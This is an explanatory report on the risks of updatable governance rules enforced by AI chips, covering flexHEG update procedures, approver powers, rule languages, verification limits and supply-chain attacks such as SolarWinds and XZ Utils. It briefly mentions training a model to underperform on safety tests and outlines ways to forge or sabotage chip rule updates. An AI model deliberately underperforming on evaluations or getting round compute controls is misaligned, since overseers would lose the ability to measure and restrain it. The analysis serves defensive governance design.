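# Risks created by updatable governance rules on AI chips

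## What updatable rules on AI chips are and how an update reaches a chip

Updatable governance rules are instructions stored with an AI chip that determine which computations the chip will run. Some authority can replace them after the chip has left the factory. AI chips, also called accelerators, are specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Researchers have proposed such rules as a way for governments to limit dangerous AI development. The most detailed proposal, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, is a set of three reports from April 2025 on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEG. As far as the public record shows, no AI chip in service enforces rules that several parties can jointly update. But the question of what harm the power to change the rules could do is easier to settle before such chips exist than afterwards.

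The example used throughout is a rule that no training run may exceed 10^26 operations unless the model has passed an approved safety test. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. The limit is ten times the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

### Why anyone wants rules on chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual case for governing AI through computing power. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers, and computing operations can be counted in a way that ideas and data cannot. Laws already use this count, but they rely on developers to report it accurately. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check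 the figure.

The problem is worse between rival states. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that governments will hesitate to restrain their own AI companies without credible assurance that their competitors are doing the same. Ordinary inspections could provide that assurance only by exposing commercial and military secrets, and no inspector would have the trust of all the major powers for such access. The flexHEG proposal would instead place a small device next to each chip to check the chip's work locally and report as little as possible.

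The rules have to be replaceable because nobody can write rules that will always work. The computing power used for frontier models has doubled roughly every six months, according to Ansari, while better methods keep reducing the amount needed for a given capability. In a few years, a limit of 10^26 operations could therefore catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. The first version of the software will also have bugs.

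### The parts of the flexHEG design

The central part is the guarantee processor, a small processor that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. It reads the data and instructions that go in and out, and it can encrypt and sign what leaves. A tamper-resistant housing called the secure enclosure surrounds both the AI chip and the guarantee processor. If sensors detect an intrusion, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys inside, and in some versions it also destroys the AI chip, for instance by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. The ruleset defines which computations are permitted. It is part of the guarantee processor's firmware, the low-level software that runs a device, so an update can replace it.

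A single chip cannot easily enforce a limit of 10^26 operations, because a large training run is spread over many thousands of chips and each can measure only its own share. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that each guarantee processor keep a log of every chip that may have contributed to the data it holds and how many operations that chip has performed. The log is sent with the data. The receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own log and, for chips listed in both, keeps the higher count.

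Giving each chip its own line in the log prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. With a single running total, A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and show 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000. With separate lines, the log correctly shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes such chips already exchange.

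A developer could still try to smuggle out a half-trained model and feed it back in disguised as new data. To counter this, Petrie and Aarne propose delaying unexplained data from outside. With a three-month delay, a developer who chained runs of 10^26 operations would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27.

The safety test in the example rule is harder. Petrie and colleagues consider it a very difficult open problem to design tests that a developer cannot game, for example by training the model to underperform on them. They also describe a cruder arrangement in which the chip checks for a signed licence that an authority grants after an audit. The rule then depends on a judgement that people make outside the chip.

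### Proving a claim and blocking a computation

The same hardware can prove that a developer followed a rule or enforce the rule directly. To provide proof, it issues an attestation, which is a signed statement about a device's identity, software or activity. An attestation can show that a model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. To enforce the limit, the guarantee processor can halt the run when the count reaches it, whatever the owner wants. A verification-only design can prove claims about how a chip was used but cannot block any use. A developer who breaks the rule on such chips will be unable to produce the proof, and regulators or other states must then decide how to respond.

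Blocking requires more of the hardware than proof does. Petrie and Aarne consider it sufficient for proof that tampering leaves visible traces, but a chip that must keep obeying a rule while a hostile owner has it needs to disable itself before the owner gets past the guarantee processor. Owners of verification-only chips can update when they please, because an attestation shows which version of the rules a chip is running. If the chip enforces the rules, designers have to make updates compulsory, because an owner who prefers the old limit could otherwise leave the new one uninstalled. Most of the dangers in the following sections come from making updates compulsory.

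Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see one large advantage in letting states block rule changes. No state could abandon the agreement overnight, because none could rewrite the rules alone. Under a verification-only agreement, a state that withdrew could immediately use all its chips for forbidden training. But if one state secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips, its rivals would still be bound, and it could refuse to sign any change that released its rivals.

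They put the comparison into a simple model of two rival powers. Let the value of keeping the agreement be 1, the value of winning an AI race *W*, the chance that a race ends in catastrophe *p*, and the chance that the first power to defect wins the race *q*. Losing and catastrophe both count as 0. Staying in the agreement is then the better choice as long as

*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1.

If *W* is 1.5 and *p* is 0.1, the agreement holds while *q* stays below about 0.74. These values are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them. If *W* is 2 and *p* is unchanged, the threshold drops to about 0.56. Quick detection under a verification-only agreement keeps *q* close to one half, because the other side can respond immediately. A secret way around enforced rules could push *q* higher. Aarne and Petrie conclude that the verification-only agreement would probably be more stable, provided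 that verification is enough to deal with the risks. The model is more useful for explaining why enforcement can backfire than for predicting what states would do.

### The basic update procedure

Aarne and Petrie's Appendix A describes a simple way to change an enforced ruleset. During assembly, the manufacturer loads the guarantee processor with the public keys of the approvers, the parties whose signatures an update needs. Aarne and Petrie expect the approvers to be major states or groups of states. A device can use a public key to check a digital signature but not to produce one. Signing requires the matching private key, which the approver keeps secret.

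Suppose three approvers decide, because of new evidence, to lower the limit in the example rule to 5 × 10^25 operations. Engineers write the new ruleset as a firmware update, and all three approvers sign it. A data centre operator then obtains the file and loads it. The signatures travel with the file, so it can arrive by any route, and the chip does not need an internet connection. The guarantee processor computes a short fingerprint of the file, checks the signatures against that fingerprint and the stored keys, counts each approver once, and installs the update only if all three signatures are valid. The flexHEG reports also assume protection against rollback, so that an owner who has installed the stricter limit cannot return to the old one. The update channel is everything the update passes through, from source code to installation.

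Owners have to keep installing updates because each one specifies an update lifetime, for example three months, which a clock inside the device tracks. If the update expires before the owner installs a newer one, the device locks down. In some versions it instead falls back on a baseline ruleset, a fixed minimum of permitted computation that later updates cannot take away, such as any work on a cluster too small to be dangerous. Petrie and colleagues warn that a baseline would be technically very challenging, because nobody could reliably fix a mistake in it.

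An update's lifetime also determines how quickly a new rule takes effect. An owner who dislikes the lower limit can keep training under the old one until the current update expires, which may take nearly three months. Aarne and Petrie suggest lifetimes of about a month for the earliest versions, when urgent repairs are likely, and longer ones as the software becomes more stable.

Without a further provision, every chip would lock if the approvers could not agree on the next update, and any approver could use that prospect to extract concessions. The procedure therefore allows a lifetime extension, a signed message that keeps the current rules valid for longer without changing them. An extension requires signatures from only a fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, but the fraction is hard to choose. If one signature were enough, an approver could publicly agree to the lower limit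 while secretly extending the old one for its own data centres, whose chips could not detect that a newer rule existed. If an extension takes two signatures out of three, any two approvers can withhold theirs and make demands of the third.

Petrie and Aarne describe a variant in which an operating licence specifies the oldest firmware version still acceptable. The licence is a signed permission that expires, and a device stops working without one. They also point out that an update can change the conditions for later updates, including who must approve them and how many signatures they need. The keys installed at the factory therefore determine who can approve updates only until an update changes them.

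### Who can hold the power, and what it consists of

The update authority is whoever can make chips accept a new ruleset or new firmware. The hardware does not determine who that is, and Petrie and colleagues mention possibilities ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. An owner might lock its own chips to the 10^26 limit for a year, in a way that it cannot undo and others can verify. On consumer devices, the manufacturer usually holds the signing key. A single government could hold it, or several could share it under a rule that any *k* of *n* signatures suffice. If five of seven must sign, any three can block a change. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, makes the same point about licences, that authority lies with whoever holds the signing key, whether a regulator or a group of representatives.

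Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. Without one, the other approvers could, for example, pass a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one country. But if every approver has a veto, the one most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can become.

An update authority has four powers, and in the basic procedure different combinations of approvers hold them.

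| Power | Applied to the example rule | Who holds it, with three approvers and extension by majority |
|---|---|---|
| To change a rule | Lower the limit to 5 × 10^25 operations | All three together |
| To refuse a change | Keep the limit at 10^26 | Any one |
| To let rules expire | Sign neither a new ruleset nor an extension, so that chips lock or fall back | Any two |
| To single out devices | Stop one company's chips while others keep running | Nobody directly, unless the design adds licences for individual devices |

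The last two are closely connected. Petrie and colleagues observe that an authority cannot count on a "stop" message, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block it. The only reliable way to turn a chip off remotely is to give it a permission that expires and then decline to renew it. A design that forces updates already allows the authority to do this to all chips at once, and a licence for each device lets it choose which chips to turn off.

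### What exists in 2026 and what does not

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Export controls, physical inspection and restrictions by cloud companies are rated "currently deployable". Software that estimates a chip's location is one step below. Tamper-resistant counting of operations on the chip, flexHEG claims, hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing are all rated "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari rates shared cryptographic control of training runs, in which several parties must sign before a run begins, as speculative. It has no prototype, and nobody has settled who the signatories should be or what happens when one of them fails to respond. An update authority made up of several states would face the same questions, although checking several signatures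 is routine, and Petrie and Aarne's sketch of a program for it fits on a page.

The ratings come from a review of published work, not from tests, and Ansari chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Designers would still have existing features to build on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already accepts only firmware with a valid signature, can attest to its configuration, and has counters that record operations. But Nvidia designed these features for security in shared data centres, and they do not protect the chip from an owner who attacks it physically. Petrie and Aarne also mention one flexHEG prototype, which measures power use from outside the chip.

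*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) describes another possible component, circuits that slow AI work by restricting the chip's memory system. In a simulation of an older Nvidia chip, cutting a memory-system resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80 per cent. The paper leaves open who should be allowed to trigger the circuits.

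Even a finished design would spread slowly. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG parts would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace others at the frontier of AI development after a manufacturer starts work. Adding parts to existing designs might take two to four years if all went well. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that older chips would meanwhile keep running with few or no guarantees.

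### Attack, accident and misuse

Updatable rules can cause harm in three ways, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others. In an attack, someone without authority gets a false ruleset onto chips, perhaps by stealing private keys or exploiting a flaw in the guarantee processor, and removes the limit of 10^26 operations or lowers it to zero. In an accident, the approvers sign an update in good faith, but a bug in it miscounts operations and stops lawful training runs around the world. In misuse, the legitimate authority writes a rule to hurt a rival or a critic, then issues it with genuine signatures in software that works as intended.

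Signature checks defend against attacks, but they would pass a faulty or abusive update if the approvers signed it. Other safeguards reduce one risk but increase another. A larger group of approvers makes misuse harder but delays the repair of a dangerous bug. Short lifetimes bring repairs to every chip sooner but give owners less time before an approver's refusal to sign shuts down their chips.

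## How richer rule languages enlarge the code that must be trusted

Approvers can stop a faulty or abusive ruleset by refusing to sign it, but only if they can tell what it will do on the chips. That depends largely on the policy language, the notation used to write rules for the chip to interpret. Anyone can check a single number, but a program of several thousand lines may contain a mistake or a trick that no reviewer notices. A more expressive language also enlarges the trusted computing base, all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the rules to hold, because it needs more machinery to carry out its rules.

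The flexHEG reports do not settle on a policy language. The table below sets out five possibilities, from the least expressive to the most.

| Policy language | A rule it can express | What approvers can establish before signing | What it adds to the trusted computing base |
|---|---|---|---|
| A changeable number | No training run above 10^26 operations | That the number lies within an agreed range | An operation counter, a clock and secure totals across chips |
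| A table of conditions | The same limit, unless the model has passed a safety test | The outcome for every combination of conditions | Whatever establishes each fact: model identification, a test runner, the test data |
| A restricted language whose programs always finish | A limit that varies by formula with the size of the cluster and the kind of arithmetic | That every rule finishes and, if the language has no loops, whether a new ruleset allows anything the old one blocked | An interpreter, and the analysis tool if approvers rely on it |
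| Bounded bytecode | Stop any run whose log of operations resembles a forbidden training method | That the program ends and stays within its own memory, but not that it enforces the intended rule | A verifier, a compiler and the built-in functions that programs may call |
| Arbitrary firmware | Anything the guarantee processor can compute | Nothing by a general method, though long effort can prove particular properties | The whole update |

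A rule language can become more powerful by expanding its vocabulary (the facts a rule may mention) or its grammar (the ways a rule may combine them). Each adds a different kind of trusted code. For example, a rule that depends on whether a model has passed a test needs trusted code to establish that fact, and a rule that contains a loop needs an interpreter that can run loops safely.

### The code behind a single number

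If the approvers can change only the number in the example rule, they might sign a small file that replaces 10^26 with 5 × 10^25, and fixed code on the chip would handle everything else. Petrie and Aarne suggest that such a change, within a specified range, might need only a small majority of approvers, while a change to the whole system would need a supermajority. Without a specified range, the approvers could set the limit to zero and block all training.

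The fixed code is larger than it appears from the rule alone. The guarantee processor needs a count of the chip's operations, which it might get from counters built into the chip, the instructions sent to the chip, or a rough estimate based on power use. It needs a clock to track the update's lifetime and time the delay on unexplained outside data. It also needs totals that no chip can falsify. In Petrie and Aarne's procedure, the operator first turns each chip off and on to clear its memory. The guarantee processor then gives itself a new session identity and sets its count to zero.

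Even this procedure has a subtle gap. A chip that streams a long result sends its log first, so later operations could influence the rest of the stream without being logged. Petrie and Aarne propose that the processor add an allowance to the count in advance and halt the stream if the chip uses it up. A programmer who overlooked the problem would leave a loophole even in a rule that consists of one number.

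Some controls require trusting much less code. The throttling circuits that Ma and Forzani simulated would add fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) and need no interpreter. But these circuits only slow the chip down, so something else has to decide when they should. Ma and Forzani suggest either a classifier on the chip, which would depend on progress in understanding the inner workings of AI models, or a signed command from a trusted authority.

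### What the safety test adds

The exception for models that have passed a safety test turns the rule from a number into a small table of conditions. Approvers can check every combination in such a table, because ten yes-or-no conditions produce only 1,024. The table is still only as reliable as the code that determines whether each condition is met. A malformed file can also crash the code that reads it, a danger covered in the section on faulty updates.

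The chip must first establish which model it is training. A fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, changes with every training step, so the guarantee processors would have to link each version to its predecessors through a chain of signed records, which Petrie and colleagues call receipts. It is also unclear where one model ends. In a mixture-of-experts system, a router sends each input to one or more of several neural networks. If a developer trained those networks separately, a guarantee processor could not easily tell that each network was part of a larger system. Each part could stay under 10^26 operations while the whole exceeded the limit. Petrie and colleagues think that dividing a system this way would hurt performance, so a lower limit could partly compensate.

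The chip could test the model at intervals during training and refuse to continue after a bad result. The trusted computing base would then also include the test data and the test runner, the program that puts questions to the model and grades its answers, since an error in either changes which runs the chip allows. The test data has to stay secret from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to do well on those questions. This secrecy is hard to reconcile with the flexHEG reports' promise of a fully open and auditable design, because developers could read the rule but not the test that decides its outcome.

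Rules about how a developer trains a model need even more information. The bare limit needs only the 30-megabyte log described earlier, but to detect a particular training method, the guarantee processors would need a record of which operations acted on which data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would produce about 10 kilobytes of such records per second. A million chips would produce 10 gigabytes per second, more than a solid-state drive can write, so no single device could store and check the record. The devices would have to summarise and analyse it jointly, using more software that everyone must trust. Petrie and Aarne estimate that creating a language to describe these workloads, with a system to check the descriptions, would take about 20 person-years, and basic automated checks another four.

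### What Rice's theorem rules out

For the more expressive languages, approvers would like a tool that checks whether any proposed ruleset does what its authors claim. Rice's theorem (1953) limits such tools. Unless a question about what a program does has the same answer for all programs, no general method can answer it correctly for every program.

No tool can determine, for every possible ruleset, whether that ruleset would ever allow a run above 10^26 operations. Such a tool could also determine whether any given program ever finishes, because someone could write a ruleset that blocks everything while the program runs and lifts all limits if it finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program.

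Some checks remain possible despite the theorem. People can still prove things about one particular program. A tool can also reject every program it cannot analyze, including some that are harmless. And because a chip has finite memory, a tool could in principle examine every state the chip might enter. In practice there are far too many states, because 30 megabytes of memory alone can hold 2 to the power of 240 million different contents.

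Restricting the rule language also makes rules easier to check, but it only partly solves the problem. If every program in a language is certain to finish, nobody needs to check whether a rule will run forever. Other questions can remain unanswerable. For example, in a language with bounded loops and numbers of unlimited size, no general method can determine whether two programs always give the same result. If the language has no loops and its inputs and numbers have a fixed size, a tool can in principle answer any such question, although hard cases may take too long.

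Petrie and Aarne mention Rice's theorem in connection with the developer's workload, not the ruleset, and they are unsure how much it matters there. A guarantee processor can log each operation as it happens and stop the run when the count reaches the limit, so it doesn't need to predict what a training program will do. Petrie and Aarne also describe a stricter alternative, in which developers declare the whole computation before it starts. This makes analysis easier but excludes programs whose next step depends on the data, including the routing in many mixture-of-experts models. Unlike the guarantee processor, approvers cannot wait to observe what happens, because they have to judge the ruleset before they sign it.

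### Cedar: giving up expressiveness to allow analysis

The designers of Amazon's Cedar language deliberately limited what it can express. Software developers use it to write authorisation policies, which determine, for instance, whether a particular employee may open a particular file. Cedar has no loops, recursion or user-defined functions, and it offers only simple wildcards instead of general regular expressions, a common notation for searching text (Cutler, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024).

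In return, a tool can translate Cedar policies into logical formulas and pass them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The solver can determine whether two sets of policies ever give different answers and, if they do, produce a request on which they differ. People who approve chip rules could use this to check whether a new ruleset blocks anything the old one allowed, instead of relying on a summary from the engineers who wrote the new rules.

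The same comparison could enforce what Aarne and Petrie call a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. They point out that voluntary updates would have much the same effect, since owners would install only the updates that gave them more freedom. But a ratchet would stop approvers from tightening the limit in response to new evidence of danger, and being able to do so is one of the main reasons for having updatable rules.

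Cedar had bugs despite its simplicity. Disselkoen, Eline, He and colleagues (2024) report in *How We Built Cedar* that they modeled the language in Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs. While writing the model and proving properties of it, they found four bugs in the component that checks policies for mistakes. They then ran the model and the production code on the same random inputs and compared the results. This and related tests uncovered 21 more bugs. The proofs cover only the model, so trust in the production code still depends partly on testing.

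Cedar would also solve only part of the problem on an AI chip, because a restricted language simplifies the rules but not the measurements they depend on. A Cedar policy could compare a total with a limit, but it has no loops for adding up a log of a million chips, so other trusted code would have to supply the total. Cedar's integers have 64 bits and stop at about 9.2 × 10^18, so a rule would have to express 10^26 operations in larger units, such as trillions of operations. (Petrie and Aarne set aside 12 bytes for each count, which is enough for about 8 × 10^28.)

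### eBPF: a verifier that keeps growing

When a restricted language can't do what Linux users want, they can use a system called eBPF to load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system. These programs can, for example, filter network traffic or monitor performance. They are loaded as bytecode, instructions for a simple imaginary processor. Before the kernel runs one, a component called the verifier traces the paths the program could take and checks that it uses memory safely and finishes. A guarantee processor that accepted rules as bytecode would need a similar verifier.

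The eBPF verifier grew from 7,306 lines of code in March 2019 to 17,904 in April 2023, according to *Unleashing Unprivileged eBPF Potential with Dynamic Sandboxing* (2023). Part of the growth came from new features, and part came from checking programs against a list of forbidden behaviours, which developers have to extend whenever someone discovers a dangerous behaviour that is missing. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) attributes the difficulty of keeping the verifier correct to its size and complexity, together with frequent changes in every kernel release. Existing proofs cover only parts of the verifier, such as its tracking of number ranges, according to *SafeBPF* (2024).

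*Code-Survey* (2024) used a language model to analyse the history of the eBPF code and counted 425 bugs in the verifier's main file and 140 in the next most affected eBPF file. The exact figures are uncertain because a language model did the classification, and more people look for bugs in heavily used code, but the gap between the two files is wide.

A cautious verifier also rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records into a space of 800 bytes. If the first record takes up *u* bytes, the program allows the second at most 800 − *u*, so the two always fit. But the verifier tracks the start and the length of the second record separately. It finds that each could be as high as 800, adds them to get 1,600, and rejects the program. A chip rule could be rejected for the same reason if it divided a budget of 10^26 operations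 between two stages of training and gave the second stage whatever the first left unused. A verifier of this type would conclude that the total might reach 2 × 10^26.

Developers respond by rewriting correct code until the verifier accepts it. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) describes how the developers of Cilium, a networking tool, restructured a policy check because the verifier had misclassified a memory address as an ordinary number. They also had to work around a verifier bug that Linux developers had already fixed, because some kernel versions lacked the fix. AI chips would also have different firmware versions, since owners can wait until an update is about to expire. One batch of chips might therefore reject a new rule that another accepted.

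In a newer approach, whoever loads a program must supply a proof that it is safe. Because proofs are hard to find but comparatively easy to check, the kernel needs only a proof checker. The proof for the two-record program has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. One such checker had about 5,000 lines of code, and Cai and colleagues found 13 previously unknown bugs when they tried to describe it formally. Some steps accepted whatever conclusion the user supplied. They forged proofs that would let unsafe programs through.

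They then wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved that it accepts a proof only if the conclusion follows. Even with this stronger guarantee, Keel ran 1.3 times as fast as the flawed checker. It also stores its mathematical rules as data, and developers can add a rule by proving only that rule, not the whole checker again. But the guarantee still depends on other components, including the C compiler and the original verifier, which has to state the safety question correctly.

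The comparison with AI chips is imperfect because Linux must guard against hostile users loading hostile programs, whereas chips would accept only rules that the approvers had signed. Verification on chips would matter most when the approvers had made a mistake or distrusted one another. A verifier like eBPF's can establish that a rule will not corrupt the guarantee processor's memory, but it would not stop a rule that banned all training.

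In practice, Linux has partly gone back to trusting people instead of checking code. Its developers have largely dismissed the idea of letting ordinary users load eBPF programs, because they regard it as unsafe. *SafeBPF* describes a proposal to replace the verifier with the compiler for Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. The kernel could then no longer check programs itself, so it would have to accept only those signed by a trusted party. AI chips that took arbitrary firmware would also be unable to check it and would have to rely on signatures.

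### seL4 and the price of proving firmware

In the basic flexHEG procedure, the ruleset is part of the firmware, so any rule change could in principle alter everything the guarantee processor does. Approvers would have to examine the entire firmware update to know what it will do.

People have proved a complete piece of low-level software correct, but it took a great deal of work. The best-known case is seL4, a very small operating-system kernel that Aarne and Petrie mention as a possible component for flexHEG. Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof that the C code met its specification ran to about 200,000 lines, roughly 23 for every line of C. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into work specific to seL4 and the rest into tools and methods that others could reuse.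 Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct.

At the same ratio, the eBPF verifier of April 2023 would need more than 400,000 lines of proof. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody designed the verifier to be proved correct and its code changes with every release.

The effort of redoing a proof after each change matters even more for updatable rules. When the seL4 team added a simple system call that combined existing ones, adjusting the proof took less than a person-week. Another change affected less than 5 per cent of the code but disturbed assumptions throughout the kernel, and proving the kernel correct again took about a person-year. If rules were part of the firmware and each update lasted three months, redoing the proof after a badly placed change could easily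 take longer than the update stayed in force. It would be better to prove a small interpreter once and keep the rules separate as data, as Keel does with its mathematical rules.

### Can a limited vocabulary restrain the authority?

A narrow rule language is attractive for political as well as technical reasons. If rules can refer only to operations, time and cluster size, the approvers cannot write a rule that singles out a company or model. They can lower the limit for everyone, but they cannot forbid a particular customer from training. On this argument, the language would protect chip owners even if all the approvers agreed to abuse their power.

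The protection is weaker than it looks, because a general rule can still target a particular party. If only one company plans a run of between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, lowering the limit to 5 × 10^25 affects that company alone. The rule against one country's chips that Aarne and Petrie fear works in the same way, and a similar rule could target a type of AI model. Ma and Forzani's simulations suggest that a simple hardware setting can also be selective. Reducing the chip's shared cache to an eighth of its size slowed the stage in which a language model reads a prompt by 71 to 80 per cent, depending on the method, but hardly affected the stage in which it writes the answer. Lengthening the cache's response time mainly slowed the writing stage. Someone who knew how a rival used its chips could therefore choose the setting that would harm that rival most.

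Rules can also be used to single out a customer if their conditions depend on outsiders. A rule that requires "a valid licence" contains no customer's name, but whoever issues the licences can refuse one to any customer. Location rules have the same weakness. In the flexHEG reports, a chip shows where it is by exchanging signals with a trusted landmark and timing the reply. If the signals identify the chip, the landmark's operator can disable it by not answering. Petrie and colleagues suggest anonymous signals as a partial remedy, although the operator might then refuse to answer any chip that did not identify itself. To prevent rules from singling out customers, designers would therefore have to examine who controls every fact that a rule may mention.

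The most serious objection is that a limited vocabulary restrains the approvers only if they cannot change it. The basic flexHEG procedure lets the same approvers replace the interpreter through a firmware update, so they can add customer names to the language whenever they like.

David Dalrymple, who developed the original flexHEG concept, wanted rulesets to restrict later rulesets, so that no update could, for example, force chips to report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that this was probably not feasible, at least in early versions. Such restrictions would require a formal language for rules and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could update, so engineers would have to get that layer exactly right the first time. The language would have to be general enough for future rules but simple enough to reason about, and engineers would have to define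 concepts such as "backdoor", "kill switch" and "phoning home" in it. Even if all this worked, Petrie and colleagues saw little guarantee that those with power over the rules would agree to limit their own power.

One compromise is to require more signatures for a new interpreter than for a change to the number. If four of seven approvers can change the number but six must sign a new interpreter, any two approvers can keep customer names out of the language, at least until an update alters the signature requirements themselves. The same two could also block an urgent repair to the interpreter. Interpreter repairs and vocabulary additions would arrive in the same kind of file, so approvers would have to check every security patch for new powers. The section on content and customers examines how rules could spread to new purposes.

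### The judgements a narrow language leaves to officials

If the rule language is too narrow to express whether a safety test was adequate or a developer's purpose was legitimate, an official has to decide. In the licensing version of the example rule, the trusted code is small and approvers can analyse it thoroughly, but an official makes the important decision, which proofs about the code do not cover.

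A richer language would return some of these decisions to the chip, but not all of them. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that misuse ultimately depends on what people do with the result of a computation, which the device cannot detect. In their example, a search for weaknesses in a computer system may involve the same computation whether the user wants to repair the weaknesses or exploit them. A chip can separate acceptable from unacceptable uses only where the computations differ technically, whether its rules take the form of arbitrary firmware or a single number.

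Richer languages are therefore most useful for questions that are technical but complicated, such as whether a developer is using a particular training method. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running locally could check a chip's logs for disguised violations. This would preserve the developer's privacy because the logs could stay on site. But the model's weights would become part of the trusted computing base, and nobody currently knows how to prove in advance what output such a model will give for a new log.

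Officials can use evidence that isn't available to a chip. Petrie and colleagues mention inspections, whistleblowers and financial intelligence as ways to tell harmful uses from helpful ones. Relying on officials reduces privacy, because they need to know who owns the chips and how they are being used. They wouldn't need this information if the chip enforced its rules entirely by itself.

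## How an attacker could send false rules through the update channel

An attacker can put false rules on AI chips without persuading the approvers to adopt them. The attacker could alter the update after the approvers have read its source code, steal their signing keys, or exploit a flaw in how chips check signatures. No chips in service use jointly updated rules, so the evidence comes from attacks on the update channels of ordinary software and from security failures at two chip makers.

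### Disabling other people's chips and freeing one's own

An attacker might want to change the example rule's limit of 10^26 operations to zero on a rival's chips, or remove the limit from chips the attacker owns. These aims require different kinds of access.

A saboteur has to get a file onto chips that somebody else owns and guards. The owner would not knowingly install it, so the file has to look genuine to people as well as pass the chip's checks. The damage may be obvious, such as every chip stopping on the same day, or concealed. Petrie and Aarne warn that states might hide functions in a flexHEG system that cause unpredictable errors and so slow down AI development. They compare this to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. Such errors would be easy to overlook. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 chips, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days,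 so engineers might blame one or two more interruptions a day on faulty hardware.

An owner who wants to escape the limit already controls delivery and installation, can take chips apart in private, and only has to make the device accept false rules. Petrie and Aarne expect a company evading domestic law to involve only a few trusted employees, since any of them might inform the authorities. However, dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's deception of emissions tests. A state could secretly assign hundreds of specialists to the task, or thousands once it had openly broken a treaty.

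One compromised device may be enough to copy a secret model out of a data centre, but a training run far above 10^26 operations needs thousands of unlocked chips. Unlocking them by opening their enclosures would take time and money for each chip, whereas a single forged update could unlock them all. The owner would then still need weeks or months to complete the forbidden run, and others might notice in that time, while a saboteur succeeds as soon as the chips stop.

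### What control of each step gives an attacker

| Step | What an attacker who controls it can do | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Hide a change in the rules or in the operation counter | Reviewers who read the code |
| Build | Produce a file that differs from the reviewed source code | Anyone who builds the file again and compares |
| Review | Get a harmful change approved | The other approvers' reviewers |
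| Signing | With enough keys, authorise any ruleset | The need to steal several keys |
| Distribution | Delay or withhold genuine updates | Other routes by which owners can get the file |
| Check on the chip | Install any file without stealing a key | The need to get the file to the chip |
| Installation | Keep the old rules for a while | The update lifetime |

An attacker who controls the computers that build the firmware can obtain genuine signatures on rules that no approver has seen, because a signature covers only the finished file. In Petrie and Aarne's sketch, each approver signs a fingerprint of the firmware after a compiler has translated it from source code into machine instructions. Reviewers mostly read the source code, because machine instructions are much harder to follow, so they can miss rules added during the translation.

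Public source code and code review can both fail to stop an attacker who becomes a trusted contributor. Someone using the name Jia Tan helped maintain XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, for more than two years and then published two releases with a backdoor in early 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. Part of the malicious code was only in the release files, so even a careful reader of the public source code would have missed it.

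In an international system, some contributors would work for states that the rules are meant to restrain. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest having states that distrust one another design the system together and justify each choice in detail, so that an unexplained choice stands out.

Stolen keys give an attacker the most lasting control, because an update can change which keys a chip will accept. A thief with enough keys could sign one update that replaces the approvers' public keys with the thief's own. The approvers could then not repair the affected chips, even if they discovered the theft quickly.

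### SolarWinds: a valid signature on altered software

The best-documented compromise of a build system happened at SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. Both the company and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) have published accounts. According to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), the intruders entered the company's network as early as January 2019. They tested their method on Orion that October and began adding malicious code to its updates in February 2020. Customers could download the altered updates from late March to early June.

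SolarWinds reported in *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* that the intruders had installed a program in its automated build system that inserted a backdoor into Orion as the system assembled it. They had not changed the stored source code, so a review of that code would not have found the backdoor. SolarWinds signed the resulting software with its legitimate certificate, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, so customers who checked the signature would have found it valid.

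After installation, the malicious file stayed inactive for about two weeks. It then gathered information about the customer's systems and contacted the intruders, who decided which customers to pursue. A cybersecurity firm found the first evidence in November 2020, about eight months after the altered updates first became available. If AI chips had an update lifetime of three months, their owners would have installed at least two more updates by then, all from the same compromised build system.

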